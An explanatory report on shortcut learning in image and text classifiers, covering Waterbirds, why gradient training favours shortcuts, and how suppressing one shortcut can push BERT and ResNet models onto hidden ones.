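# Is reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts enough for robustness, or must it also be trained to use the intended features?

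## What are shortcuts and intended features, and when does a classifier count as robust?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The trained network tends to work well on new pictures that resemble the training set, but it can fail badly on pictures that differ from it. A common reason is that the network has learned to use a cue that accompanied the label in training but has no fixed connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects cases from across the field. Networks that recognised cows on grassland missed them on a beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data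 but surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could get a decent score by using each hospital's pneumonia rate.

Such a cue is a shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature. It is a property of the input that predicts the label in training but might not do so in deployment. The intended feature, or core feature, is the property that the designers want the classifier to base its decision on. Much research tries to stop networks from using shortcuts. A further question is whether that is enough for robustness, or whether training must also push the network towards the intended features. A concrete case makes this question easier to think about.

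### Waterbirds and its four groups

The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a new background. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the intended feature and the background is the shortcut.

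Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the 4,795 training images fall into them very unevenly:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The paper matches them to the groups in the reverse order, but only the assignment above fits the 95% split and the 56 waterbirds on land that Sagawa and colleagues report.

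Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the network is on image xᵢ with label yᵢ, and n is the number of images. Every image has the same weight, so a group's weight is proportional to its size. Waterbirds on land have 1.2% of the weight, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be 98.8% accurate. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95.0%) but wrong on every image where the bird and background don't match.

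Trained networks fall between that rule and the intended one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to convergence in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly and scored 97.3% on average on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, because the test set puts equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water to make the rare groups large enough to measure. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was 93.8% and the worst group scored 6.7%, which is close to what the background alone would give.

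The problem shows up in worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A good reason to prefer this measure to the average is that it gives a lower bound on accuracy for any new mixture of the same four groups, including one in which all the waterbirds are in forests. If the groups have shares q₁ to q₄, accuracy on the mixture is the sum of each share times the accuracy on that group, and this weighted average cannot fall below the lowest of the four group accuracies.

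High worst-group accuracy does not guarantee high accuracy on new backgrounds, such as a car park or a snowfield, or under changes to a shortcut that nobody used to define the groups. Calling a classifier robust always means that it is robust to some stated range of changes, and on Waterbirds that range is usually just the four groups.

### Which solution is the intended one?

The training images and labels don't determine whether the bird or the background is the intended feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone might want the classifier to decide by habitat, which would make the background relevant and the bird spurious. The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being found near water, from those introduced by data collection. If one photographer supplied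 and signed all the waterbird pictures, the signature would predict the label perfectly despite having nothing to do with birds.

Researchers have not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can disturb. The Waterbirds background meets the first two definitions. It does not obviously meet the third, because turning a lake into a forest is not a tiny change.

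Geirhos and colleagues use distribution shift to sort decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule. The next contains the rules that solve the training set, some of which merely overfit, like a lookup table that stores each training image with its label. The third contains the rules that also solve a fresh test set drawn from the same distribution. Shortcuts belong in this set because a standard test cannot distinguish them from the intended solution. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also works on out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

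In their toy example, the training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). A simple fully connected network learned to judge by location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because its architecture makes it hard to use position. Which rule a network learns therefore depends partly on its architecture.

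They add that for complex problems, "intended solutions are mostly impossible to formalise". In Waterbirds, for example, Sagawa and colleagues defined "waterbird" by a list of species, but nobody has written down in terms of pixels what a pelican, a puffin and a mallard have in common that a sparrow lacks. If anyone could, the task wouldn't need machine learning. The designers can only supply examples, and their choice of examples affects how close the network gets to the intended solution.

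### Why training favours shortcuts

Which feature a network uses depends on both how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label completely, while the background predicts it correctly only 95% of the time, but a network may still use the background if it is easier to extract.

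They separated the two by generating data from a pair of hidden features and controlling each property directly. The intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The shortcut agreed less often, but they could amplify its signal in the input. They then compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically optimal classifier for the same data did. When the shortcut was amplified 64-fold relative to the intended feature, networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, even when it agreed with the label only 85% of the time. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks. The area an object covers in a picture had a similar effect, which suggests one reason why classifiers rely on backgrounds when identifying birds.

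A test on Waterbirds images gave similar evidence. The researchers held the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched pictures dropped much further than it would for an optimal classifier. It recovered when the researchers made the background less available by enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of the background or removing the background's colour.

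Availability describes which features a network relies on, but not why it would keep any weight on the background when the bird alone could bring the training loss to zero. Part of the reason is that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights in small steps, tends toward particular solutions among those that fit the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent converges very slowly to the direction of the boundary with the widest margin. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

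*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that whether the widest margin leads to the shortcut depends on the geometry of the data. The version of its example below uses two features and made-up numbers. Let *b* be the evidence from the bird and *s* the evidence from the background, with positive values pointing to "waterbird". Landbirds have the same values as waterbirds, but with both signs flipped.

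In a simple first dataset, waterbirds on water are at (1, 1) and waterbirds on land are at (1, −1). The widest-margin boundary is the line *b* = 0, which ignores the background. It stays there however rare waterbirds on land are, because the margin depends on where the points are, not how many there are.

Now suppose the few waterbirds on land are unmistakable, at (3, −1). The line *b* = 0 still classifies everything correctly, with a margin of 1. But the diagonal line *b* + *s* = 0 is √2 (about 1.41) from both kinds of waterbird. No line has a larger margin, since √2 is half the distance between (1, 1) and its mirror image. Gradient descent therefore moves toward a classifier that gives bird and background equal weight. A new waterbird on land with slightly fainter bird evidence, at (0.8, −1), scores −0.2, so the classifier labels it a landbird, even though the bird evidence alone would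 have given the right answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that rare groups typically lie further from the boundary. On two standard image datasets, they observed that separating more data takes larger weights, which means a narrower margin, probably because a larger sample includes more hard cases. A majority group of several thousand images will then contain more birds near the boundary than a minority group of a few dozen. They also found a second mechanism, which operates even on the tidy dataset. When 95% of backgrounds match, the first gradient step increases the background's weight nine-tenths as much as the bird's. The excess then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so some of it remains after any training run of practical length.

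Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on one feature that determined the label perfectly, a shortcut that was ten times larger in scale and right 90% of the time, and 298 features that were random noise. The classifier fitted all 1,000 training examples with a loss of around one billionth, so the optimisation had not got stuck. On test data with the shortcut's correlation reversed, its accuracy was below 40%. It had classified most training examples by the shortcut and memorised the exceptions through their noise.

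Differences in set-up probably explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear models but a clear bias once they added a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation. Their data had no noise columns that a linear model could use to memorize the exceptions, and the two classes overlapped, so no boundary could fit every example. In any case, a model may not learn to rely on the intended feature even when that feature perfectly predicts the training labels.

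### What a network encodes and what it uses

A neural network can represent a feature without relying on it much. All the layers before the last turn the image into a long list of numbers, called the representation. The last layer, called the readout, takes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into an answer. The readout may give a feature in the representation little weight, or another feature may outweigh it.

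Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar on their own version of Waterbirds. An ordinarily trained network scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the background of the test images with plain grey, without retraining it. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on those images, so the first network had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as it could have without the shortcut. Even a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94% when tested on grey. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, which presumably helped, though the researchers report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

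If a network's representation is sound, it may be enough to fix how the network uses it. Last-layer retraining does this by refitting only the final layer, usually on balanced data. However, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the retrained network is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

Trained networks do not always represent every predictive feature well. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, froze trained networks and fitted a simple linear classifier to their internal activations to see which features it could recover. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly in the training images, colour was almost perfectly recoverable after training and shape much less so. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. In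 other experiments, networks represented an easy, weakly predictive feature at the expense of a harder, more predictive one. Adjusting only the final layer of such a network is limited by how poorly the earlier layers represent the feature it needs.

### Ignoring the shortcut and using the intended feature

A classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its prediction changes when that feature changes and everything else stays fixed. A bird classifier relies on the background if swapping a lake for a forest changes its answer, and on the bird if swapping a gull for a sparrow does. A classifier can ignore the background shortcut without using the bird. For example, one that answers "landbird" to every picture has zero reliance on both the background and the bird.

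| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Uses background | Uses bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "landbird" | 76.8% | 0% | no | no |
| Background only | 95.0% | 0% | yes | no |
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | 97.3% | 60.0% | yes | yes |
| Bird only, without error | 100% | 100% | no | yes |

No sensible method would produce the constant classifier, because methods that penalise reliance on the background also train the network to predict the labels, and a constant answer gets 1,113 training images wrong. But a network that can't use the background has to reduce its loss by some other means. It could use the bird, but it could also memorise individual images or use another shortcut, such as the photographer's signature if the waterbird pictures were signed. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues memorised its exceptions even though a perfect feature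 was available.

In this report, *suppression* means any training step that aims to reduce the influence of shortcuts, and *promotion* means any step that aims to make the network learn or use intended features. One claim is that suppression suffices, because once the shortcut is removed, training the network to predict the labels is enough to make it learn and use the intended features. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, identify this as the intuition behind many methods that steer language models away from particular shortcuts in the expectation that they will learn task-relevant features instead. The grey-background result supports the claim in the most favourable case, where the network has already learned the intended feature and only the shortcut interferes.

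The opposing claim is that promotion is needed too, at least for some tasks. Ravichander and colleagues lean towards this view, and suggest that debiasing alone may not be enough for many problems of language understanding. Suppression is easier to carry out, which helps to explain its popularity. A designer who wants to suppress the background only has to say which pictures have water in them, whereas promoting the bird requires some way of indicating a feature that nobody can fully describe. If suppression were enough, designers could skip that harder job, so it matters what a network learns after a shortcut is taken away.

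## Does a model learn the task once it is trained away from a shortcut?

Suppressing a shortcut makes it harder for a network to fit the training data that way, but doesn't determine what the network will use instead. If the network's answers no longer depend on the targeted shortcut, it may learn the intended feature. It may also switch to another shortcut that the designers didn't notice and so didn't penalise. Or it may find nothing that carries over to new inputs, and end up memorising its training examples or guessing.

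A test for the targeted shortcut can't distinguish these outcomes, because reliance on that shortcut is low in all of them. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the network has learned the task, unless there is some other reason to rule out switching and failure. This reasoning is hard to fault, but it leaves open how often switching and failure happen. A defender of suppression could reply that networks will usually find the intended feature, because it is usually the best predictor left once the shortcut is gone.

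That reply is hard to check on ordinary data because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a real dataset. Ravichander and colleagues therefore built datasets and inserted the shortcuts themselves. They then applied three popular suppression methods, which language researchers usually call debiasing methods, and examined what the networks learned instead.

### How the three methods work

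All three methods use a second, much simpler predictor, the shortcut model, which bases its answer on the targeted shortcut alone. For training example *i*, pᵢ is the probability that the shortcut model gives to the correct label, and qᵢ is the probability that the main network gives to that label. With two labels, pᵢ is 0.5 if the shortcut is absent, and close to 1 if the shortcut is present and points to the correct label.

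Example reweighting gives less weight to the examples that the shortcut model gets right. The loss for a small batch of examples is

Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log qᵢ), where wᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 − pⱼ)

Ordinary training weights all examples equally. Here, compared with an example without the shortcut, one where the shortcut points to the right answer (pᵢ = 0.9) gets a fifth of the weight, and one where it points to the wrong answer (pᵢ = 0.1) gets nearly twice the weight.

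Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, rescales them to sum to 1, and trains the main network on the combined answer:

−log cᵢ, where cᵢ = pᵢqᵢ / (pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ))

When the shortcut model is confident and right, the combined answer is good whatever the main network does, so the main network gains little by learning the shortcut too. After training, engineers discard the shortcut model and use the main network alone.

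Confidence regularisation begins with an ordinarily trained network, which gives label *k* the probability zᵢₖ. It flattens those probabilities on examples that the shortcut model gets right, and trains a new network to match the flattened version:

−Σₖ tᵢₖ · log qᵢₖ, where tᵢₖ = zᵢₖ^(1−pᵢ) / (zᵢₖ^(1−pᵢ) + (1 − zᵢₖ)^(1−pᵢ))

Here qᵢₖ is the main network's probability for label *k*. The table gives example values for a main network that is still undecided (qᵢ = 0.5) and an ordinary network that was 95% sure of the correct label.

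| | Shortcut absent (p = 0.5) | Shortcut fairly reliable (p = 0.9) | Shortcut certain (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting: weight before rescaling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Product of experts: loss on the example | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Confidence regularisation: target for the correct label | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

When the shortcut model is certain about an example, the network learns nothing from that example under the first two methods and learns to be undecided about it under the third. None of these losses refers to the intended feature. The network has to learn that feature from the remaining examples through ordinary training, and those examples may contain other shortcuts.

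### Six tasks with a hidden shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues used BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers commonly fine-tune (train further on a particular task) to make text classifiers. Each of their six tasks is a yes-or-no question about a pair of sequences. Three use lists of ten numbers:

- Greater number: is the first number in list 1 larger than the first number in list 2?
- Sum: do the first five numbers in list 1 have a larger total than the first five in list 2?
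- Factorisation: is the total of the first five numbers, in either list, divisible by 7, 11 or 13?

The other three use sentences:

- Lexical inference: do two sentences differ by a synonym or by an antonym?
- Logical inference: does a statement full of "and" and "or" about who is walking down the street follow from a list of names?
- Commonsense inference: does a pronoun refer to the person named? For "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", the network has to work out that "he" is the sniper.

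Each dataset contains a targeted shortcut and a hidden one, and the suppression methods use information about only the targeted one. In lexical inference, for instance, the basic sentence is "What the group hate most is the sickness". For the targeted shortcut, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some synonym pairs and to "love" in some antonym pairs. For the hidden one, they began each sentence in a pair with "What we think" or "What we believe", using the same opening for synonyms and different openings for antonyms.

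They measured reliance as the share of predictions that agree with the shortcut, on data where the shortcut has no connection with the right answer. A network that ignores the shortcut scores about 0.5, and one that always follows it scores 1. Ordinary training gave scores between 0.847 and 0.986 for the targeted shortcuts. Reweighting and product of experts brought all of these down to about 0.5. The scores for the hidden shortcuts were as follows:

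| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorisation | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

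In lexical inference, reweighting cut the model's agreement with the targeted shortcut (the words "like" and "love") from 0.902 to 0.486, but raised its agreement with the hidden shortcut from 0.750 to 0.999. Accuracy on sentences with neither shortcut barely changed, from 67.6% to 67.1%. A team that knew only about the targeted shortcut would have tested only for that one and concluded that the method had worked.

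The paper describes the increase as consistent, which is true of reweighting and product of experts on all six tasks. Confidence regularisation lowered agreement with the hidden shortcut on three of them. On one of those three, commonsense inference, the network lost much of its reliance on both shortcuts but learned nothing in their place, since it still scored 49.8% on clean examples, no better than guessing.

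Under reweighting and product of experts, switching was almost total on factorisation and commonsense inference, the two tasks that BERT couldn't do at all. But inability doesn't explain every case, because switching was just as complete on lexical inference, where the networks still got more than two-thirds of the clean examples right. On logical inference, the ordinarily trained network answered every clean example correctly. Reweighting left that figure at 99.7% but raised the network's agreement with the hidden shortcut from 0.637 to 0.904. So a network can learn the intended feature and still follow a shortcut when one is available.

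### When suppression is enough

One could object that the hidden shortcut makes the test unfair, since the network might have to learn the task if designers could find and suppress every shortcut. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the datasets with only the targeted shortcut. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on examples without that shortcut.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
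|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorisation | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Suppressing a shortcut improved accuracy on the greater-number task, as defenders of suppression would expect, but not on factorisation. BERT could compare two numbers, but a shortcut was getting in the way, and reweighting raised its accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. On factorisation, all three methods nearly eliminated or greatly reduced reliance on the shortcut, but accuracy stayed at about 50%. The researchers' explanation is that suppression can help if the task is accessible to the model and the model is merely exploiting a shortcut, but it can't make an inaccessible task accessible.

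To measure accessibility, they estimated each task's description length, which is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the inputs and a model that learns as the labels arrive. Labels that the model can predict take fewer bits to send. With two equally common labels, guessing requires one bit per example. The factorisation test set has 16,417 examples and its description length was 16,426 bits, so BERT had found no usable pattern. The greater-number task, with a test set of nearly the same size, needed only 3,877 bits.

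The measure is less helpful for the sentence tasks, where it was computed on 476 examples each. It was nearly the same for logical inference (477 bits) and commonsense inference (480 bits), although BERT eventually scored 99.9% on the first and 50.3% on the second. Logical inference had 20,000 training examples and commonsense inference had 2,080, so accessibility probably depends on the amount of data as well as the model and the task.

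These methods can also fail when the task is accessible to the model. BERT could do the sum task and lexical inference to some extent, with room to improve on both, but none of the three methods improved its accuracy on either. Product of experts lowered its accuracy on the sum task by 15 points. In further experiments on lexical inference, reweighting and product of experts worked better with more training data, but wrong labels in the training set made models trained with either method rely more on the hidden shortcut. Deleting the examples that contained the targeted shortcut worked badly when the shortcut was common, because few examples were left to learn from.

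### Suppressed shortcuts can stay in the representation

These experiments measured the networks' answers, but earlier work had examined how suppression changes their representations. The results gave another reason to doubt that suppression leads networks to better features. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, hypotheses that reuse the premise's words are usually entailed, so networks learn to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment.

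They froze each trained network and fitted a probe, a linear classifier, to predict from the representation whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. They scored the probe by compression, which is how many times shorter the labels' description length is with the probe than with guessing. A higher score means the overlap is easier to extract. BERT scored 1.9 before any fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI. After fine-tuning with various suppression methods, it scored between 3.6 and 4.9.

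The same methods did improve the networks' answers. On HANS, a test set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, ordinary BERT recognised 38.9% of the relevant pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow, while the debiased networks recognised between 53.2% and 75.3%. Increasing the strength of one method step by step made the shortcut steadily easier to extract. But on SNLI, an older inference dataset, two of the seven debiased networks encoded the overlap less strongly than ordinary BERT did and still did better on HANS.

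Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine linguistic properties, including the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject, and found that suppression made hardly any difference to them. This is weak evidence against the idea that a network trained away from a shortcut develops a richer understanding of language in general. It is weak because none of the nine properties is the intended feature for inference.

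Two later papers also found that debiasing methods can make shortcuts easier to extract, and each reported a method that avoids this. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), every method tested on MNLI except the paper's own, DCT, made several shortcuts easier to extract. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) measured compression, which is higher when a shortcut is easier to extract. For word overlap, it was 2.9 under ordinary training, 3.9 under product of experts and 4.5 under confidence regularisation. The paper's own method blends the representations of typical training examples with those of examples from the same class where the shortcut fails. It reduced compression to 2.7 and had the best accuracy on HANS (75.6%, against 62.4% for ordinary training), so a model can become more robust without encoding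 the shortcut more strongly.

Erasing shortcuts directly from a model's representation, rather than training the model away from them, can lower accuracy on the original task. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) identified the directions in BERT's representation that carried several MNLI shortcuts and removed them mathematically. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI fell by about 15 points, presumably because the network had been using some of those directions for the task itself.

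It isn't clear how much an encoded shortcut matters if the readout doesn't use it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that a probe's success doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe finds. A network may even need to detect word overlap to discount it. But later training could bring the shortcut back into use, since the network still encodes it.

### When the shortcut and the task are entangled

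A recent workshop paper tried to separate harmless encoding from the harmful kind. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and fitted two linear probes at each layer, one for the label and one for the shortcut. If the probes' coefficient vectors are w_c and w_s, their entanglement is

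|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

This is the absolute cosine of the angle between the shortcut's direction and the direction the network uses for the task. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are parallel. The hypothesis is that a shortcut does the most damage when the two directions align.

Singh tested this with three shortcuts. The first two were in a sentiment dataset. In one, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut was word overlap in MNLI. With 2,000 training examples, the capitalization shortcut reduced Llama's accuracy on clean sentences from 93.2% when no training examples had it to 49.0% when 99% did.

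Singh then trained on 10,000 examples, again with the shortcut in 99% of them, and added a penalty for alignment between the two directions:

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |
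| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% |

For word overlap, "clean" means a balanced test set in which overlap doesn't predict the label. In the speaker-prefix runs, a probe could read the shortcut almost perfectly from the representation, but entanglement was already below 0.01 after ordinary training, and the penalty didn't help. In the capitals runs, entanglement was 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma, and the penalty reduced it to 0.07 and 0.05. Singh concludes that entanglement indicates when suppression is worthwhile.

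That would be a useful diagnostic, but the evidence for it is thin. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points and both small losses are exactly 0.2. Separate training runs on different models and tasks would not normally produce such uniform results. The measure also fails to separate the cases cleanly in the paper's other experiments. In the plots of entanglement during training, Llama's values for the speaker prefix cover about the same range as its values for word overlap, roughly 0.1 to 0.15. And in the first set of runs, Llama's accuracy with and without the shortcut differed by 30 points for the speaker prefix, twice the gap for word overlap, so low entanglement did not make the prefix harmless. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

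### What changes with stronger models

The finding that BERT can't learn factorisation or resolve pronouns doesn't extend to current language models. Ravichander and colleagues found largely the same behaviour when they tested DeBERTa-large, a stronger successor, on their three sentence tasks, but current models resolve such pronouns easily and can write a short program to test for divisibility. Which tasks are inaccessible depends on the model, and there are fewer of them as models improve.

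Switching to another shortcut requires only that the data contain another cue that predicts the label, and a stronger network can extract at least as many cues as a weaker one. So the part of the argument about unlearnable tasks should weaken as models improve, while the part about hidden shortcuts should still hold. Recent studies mostly fit this expectation, though none is as direct a test as the original experiment.

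*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) gives the clearest case of suppression being enough. Sun and Troitskii put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review in a training set, then fine-tuned a small language model on the reviews. Before fine-tuning, the model classified reviews with 88% accuracy. Afterwards it scored about 51% on a test set where half the positive and half the negative reviews carried the marker. They then split the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix into components ordered by size, and kept only the largest 5%. This undid most of the fine-tuning, and accuracy returned to about 87%. The model could already recognise sentiment before fine-tuning, so it didn't need to learn the task after the shortcut was removed.

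That favours suppression only where the model has already learned the task in earlier training. If it learns part of the task during fine-tuning, undoing all of the fine-tuning would remove that learning too. On four ordinary datasets with natural shortcuts, Sun and Troitskii looked for the best result with an accuracy loss of less than two points. Within that limit, discarding the smaller components narrowed the gap between the groups that a shortcut helps and those it hurts by 23% to 68%, so much of the gap often remained.

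Better pretraining can also improve robustness more than suppressing shortcuts does. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, ordinary BERT scored about 52% overall on HANS, and product of experts raised this to 64%. RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, scored 74.5% without suppression, and product of experts added another 3.5 points. RoBERTa also didn't rely on three shortcuts that BERT used. But the advantage didn't extend to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of a religion or ethnic group tend to accompany toxic language. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy there under ordinary training was 55.7%, below BERT's 59.0%. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups raised both to about 72%. RoBERTa had evidently learned more about inference from its pretraining, but this hadn't weakened the association between identity and toxicity.

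Larger models also learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added seven subtler kinds of shortcut to review and emotion datasets, for example by pairing certain labels with formal language or with prose resembling Hemingway's. BERT relied on all seven. Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were not reliably more robust, and none of the robust-training methods tested worked against every kind of shortcut. Korakakis and colleagues found that suppressing shortcuts remained useful as models grew, at least up to 3 billion parameters. Their method raised average accuracy across five test sets by 6.0 points on BERT-large and 6.5 on the much larger T5-3B.

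Much more capable models still have trouble when several shortcuts favour the same answer. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, wrote inference problems containing five cues that favour "entailment", including high word overlap and a man in a typically male job. In a later version of the paper, they tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models. The four models scored between 54% and 63%, even when allowed to reason at length. When each problem contained only three of the cues, GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% without reasoning and 87.9% with it.

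The five-cue scores probably exaggerate the problem. A third of the items are labeled "neutral" because the premise doesn't give the person's sex. For example, a constable named Alex might be a woman, so "He" in the hypothesis might be someone else. Many readers would take "He" to mean Alex, and a model that always did so would get every neutral item wrong and score at most 67%. The researchers also prompted these models rather than training them on the task, so the result shows that shortcuts persist in strong models, but not what a model would use instead if a shortcut were suppressed.

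*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) comes closer to that question. It applied four methods to ten language models, each time to reduce one kind of social stereotype (gender, profession, religion or race). Reducing one kind often made another worse, and most runs also damaged the model's general performance. These methods adjust a finished model or its prompt rather than train it to fit labels, so the mechanism may differ from the switching in BERT. But here too, testing only the targeted bias would have missed the harm.

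## Why can suppressing one shortcut increase errors from another, and how many must be removed?

When Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT to rely less on one planted shortcut, it often relied more on another. Image classifiers do this too. For a simple kind of classifier, a mathematical account now explains why this happens and how many shortcuts a designer has to remove.

### Two shortcuts in the same picture

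Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the effect after the arcade game in which a player hits one mole and another pops up. They objected that researchers mostly tested suppression methods on datasets with one shortcut, such as Waterbirds, although real photographs contain many, so they built UrbanCars, which has two.

Each UrbanCars picture shows a car in the middle, a background and another object to the car's right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). In the training set, 95% of the cars of each type have a matching background, such as an alley for urban cars or a forest road for country cars. Independently of the background, 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars. Both cues therefore match the car in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly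 one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was wrong, 11.2 points when only the object was wrong, and 69.2 points when both were.

Li and colleagues then gave several suppression methods the group labels for just one of the shortcuts, as is usual when a real dataset's annotations are incomplete. The table shows two of them. Group DRO gives extra weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss, and subsampling discards examples until all groups are the same size. Each figure is the difference in points from the method's accuracy on the training mix.

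| Method | Shortcut labels used | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

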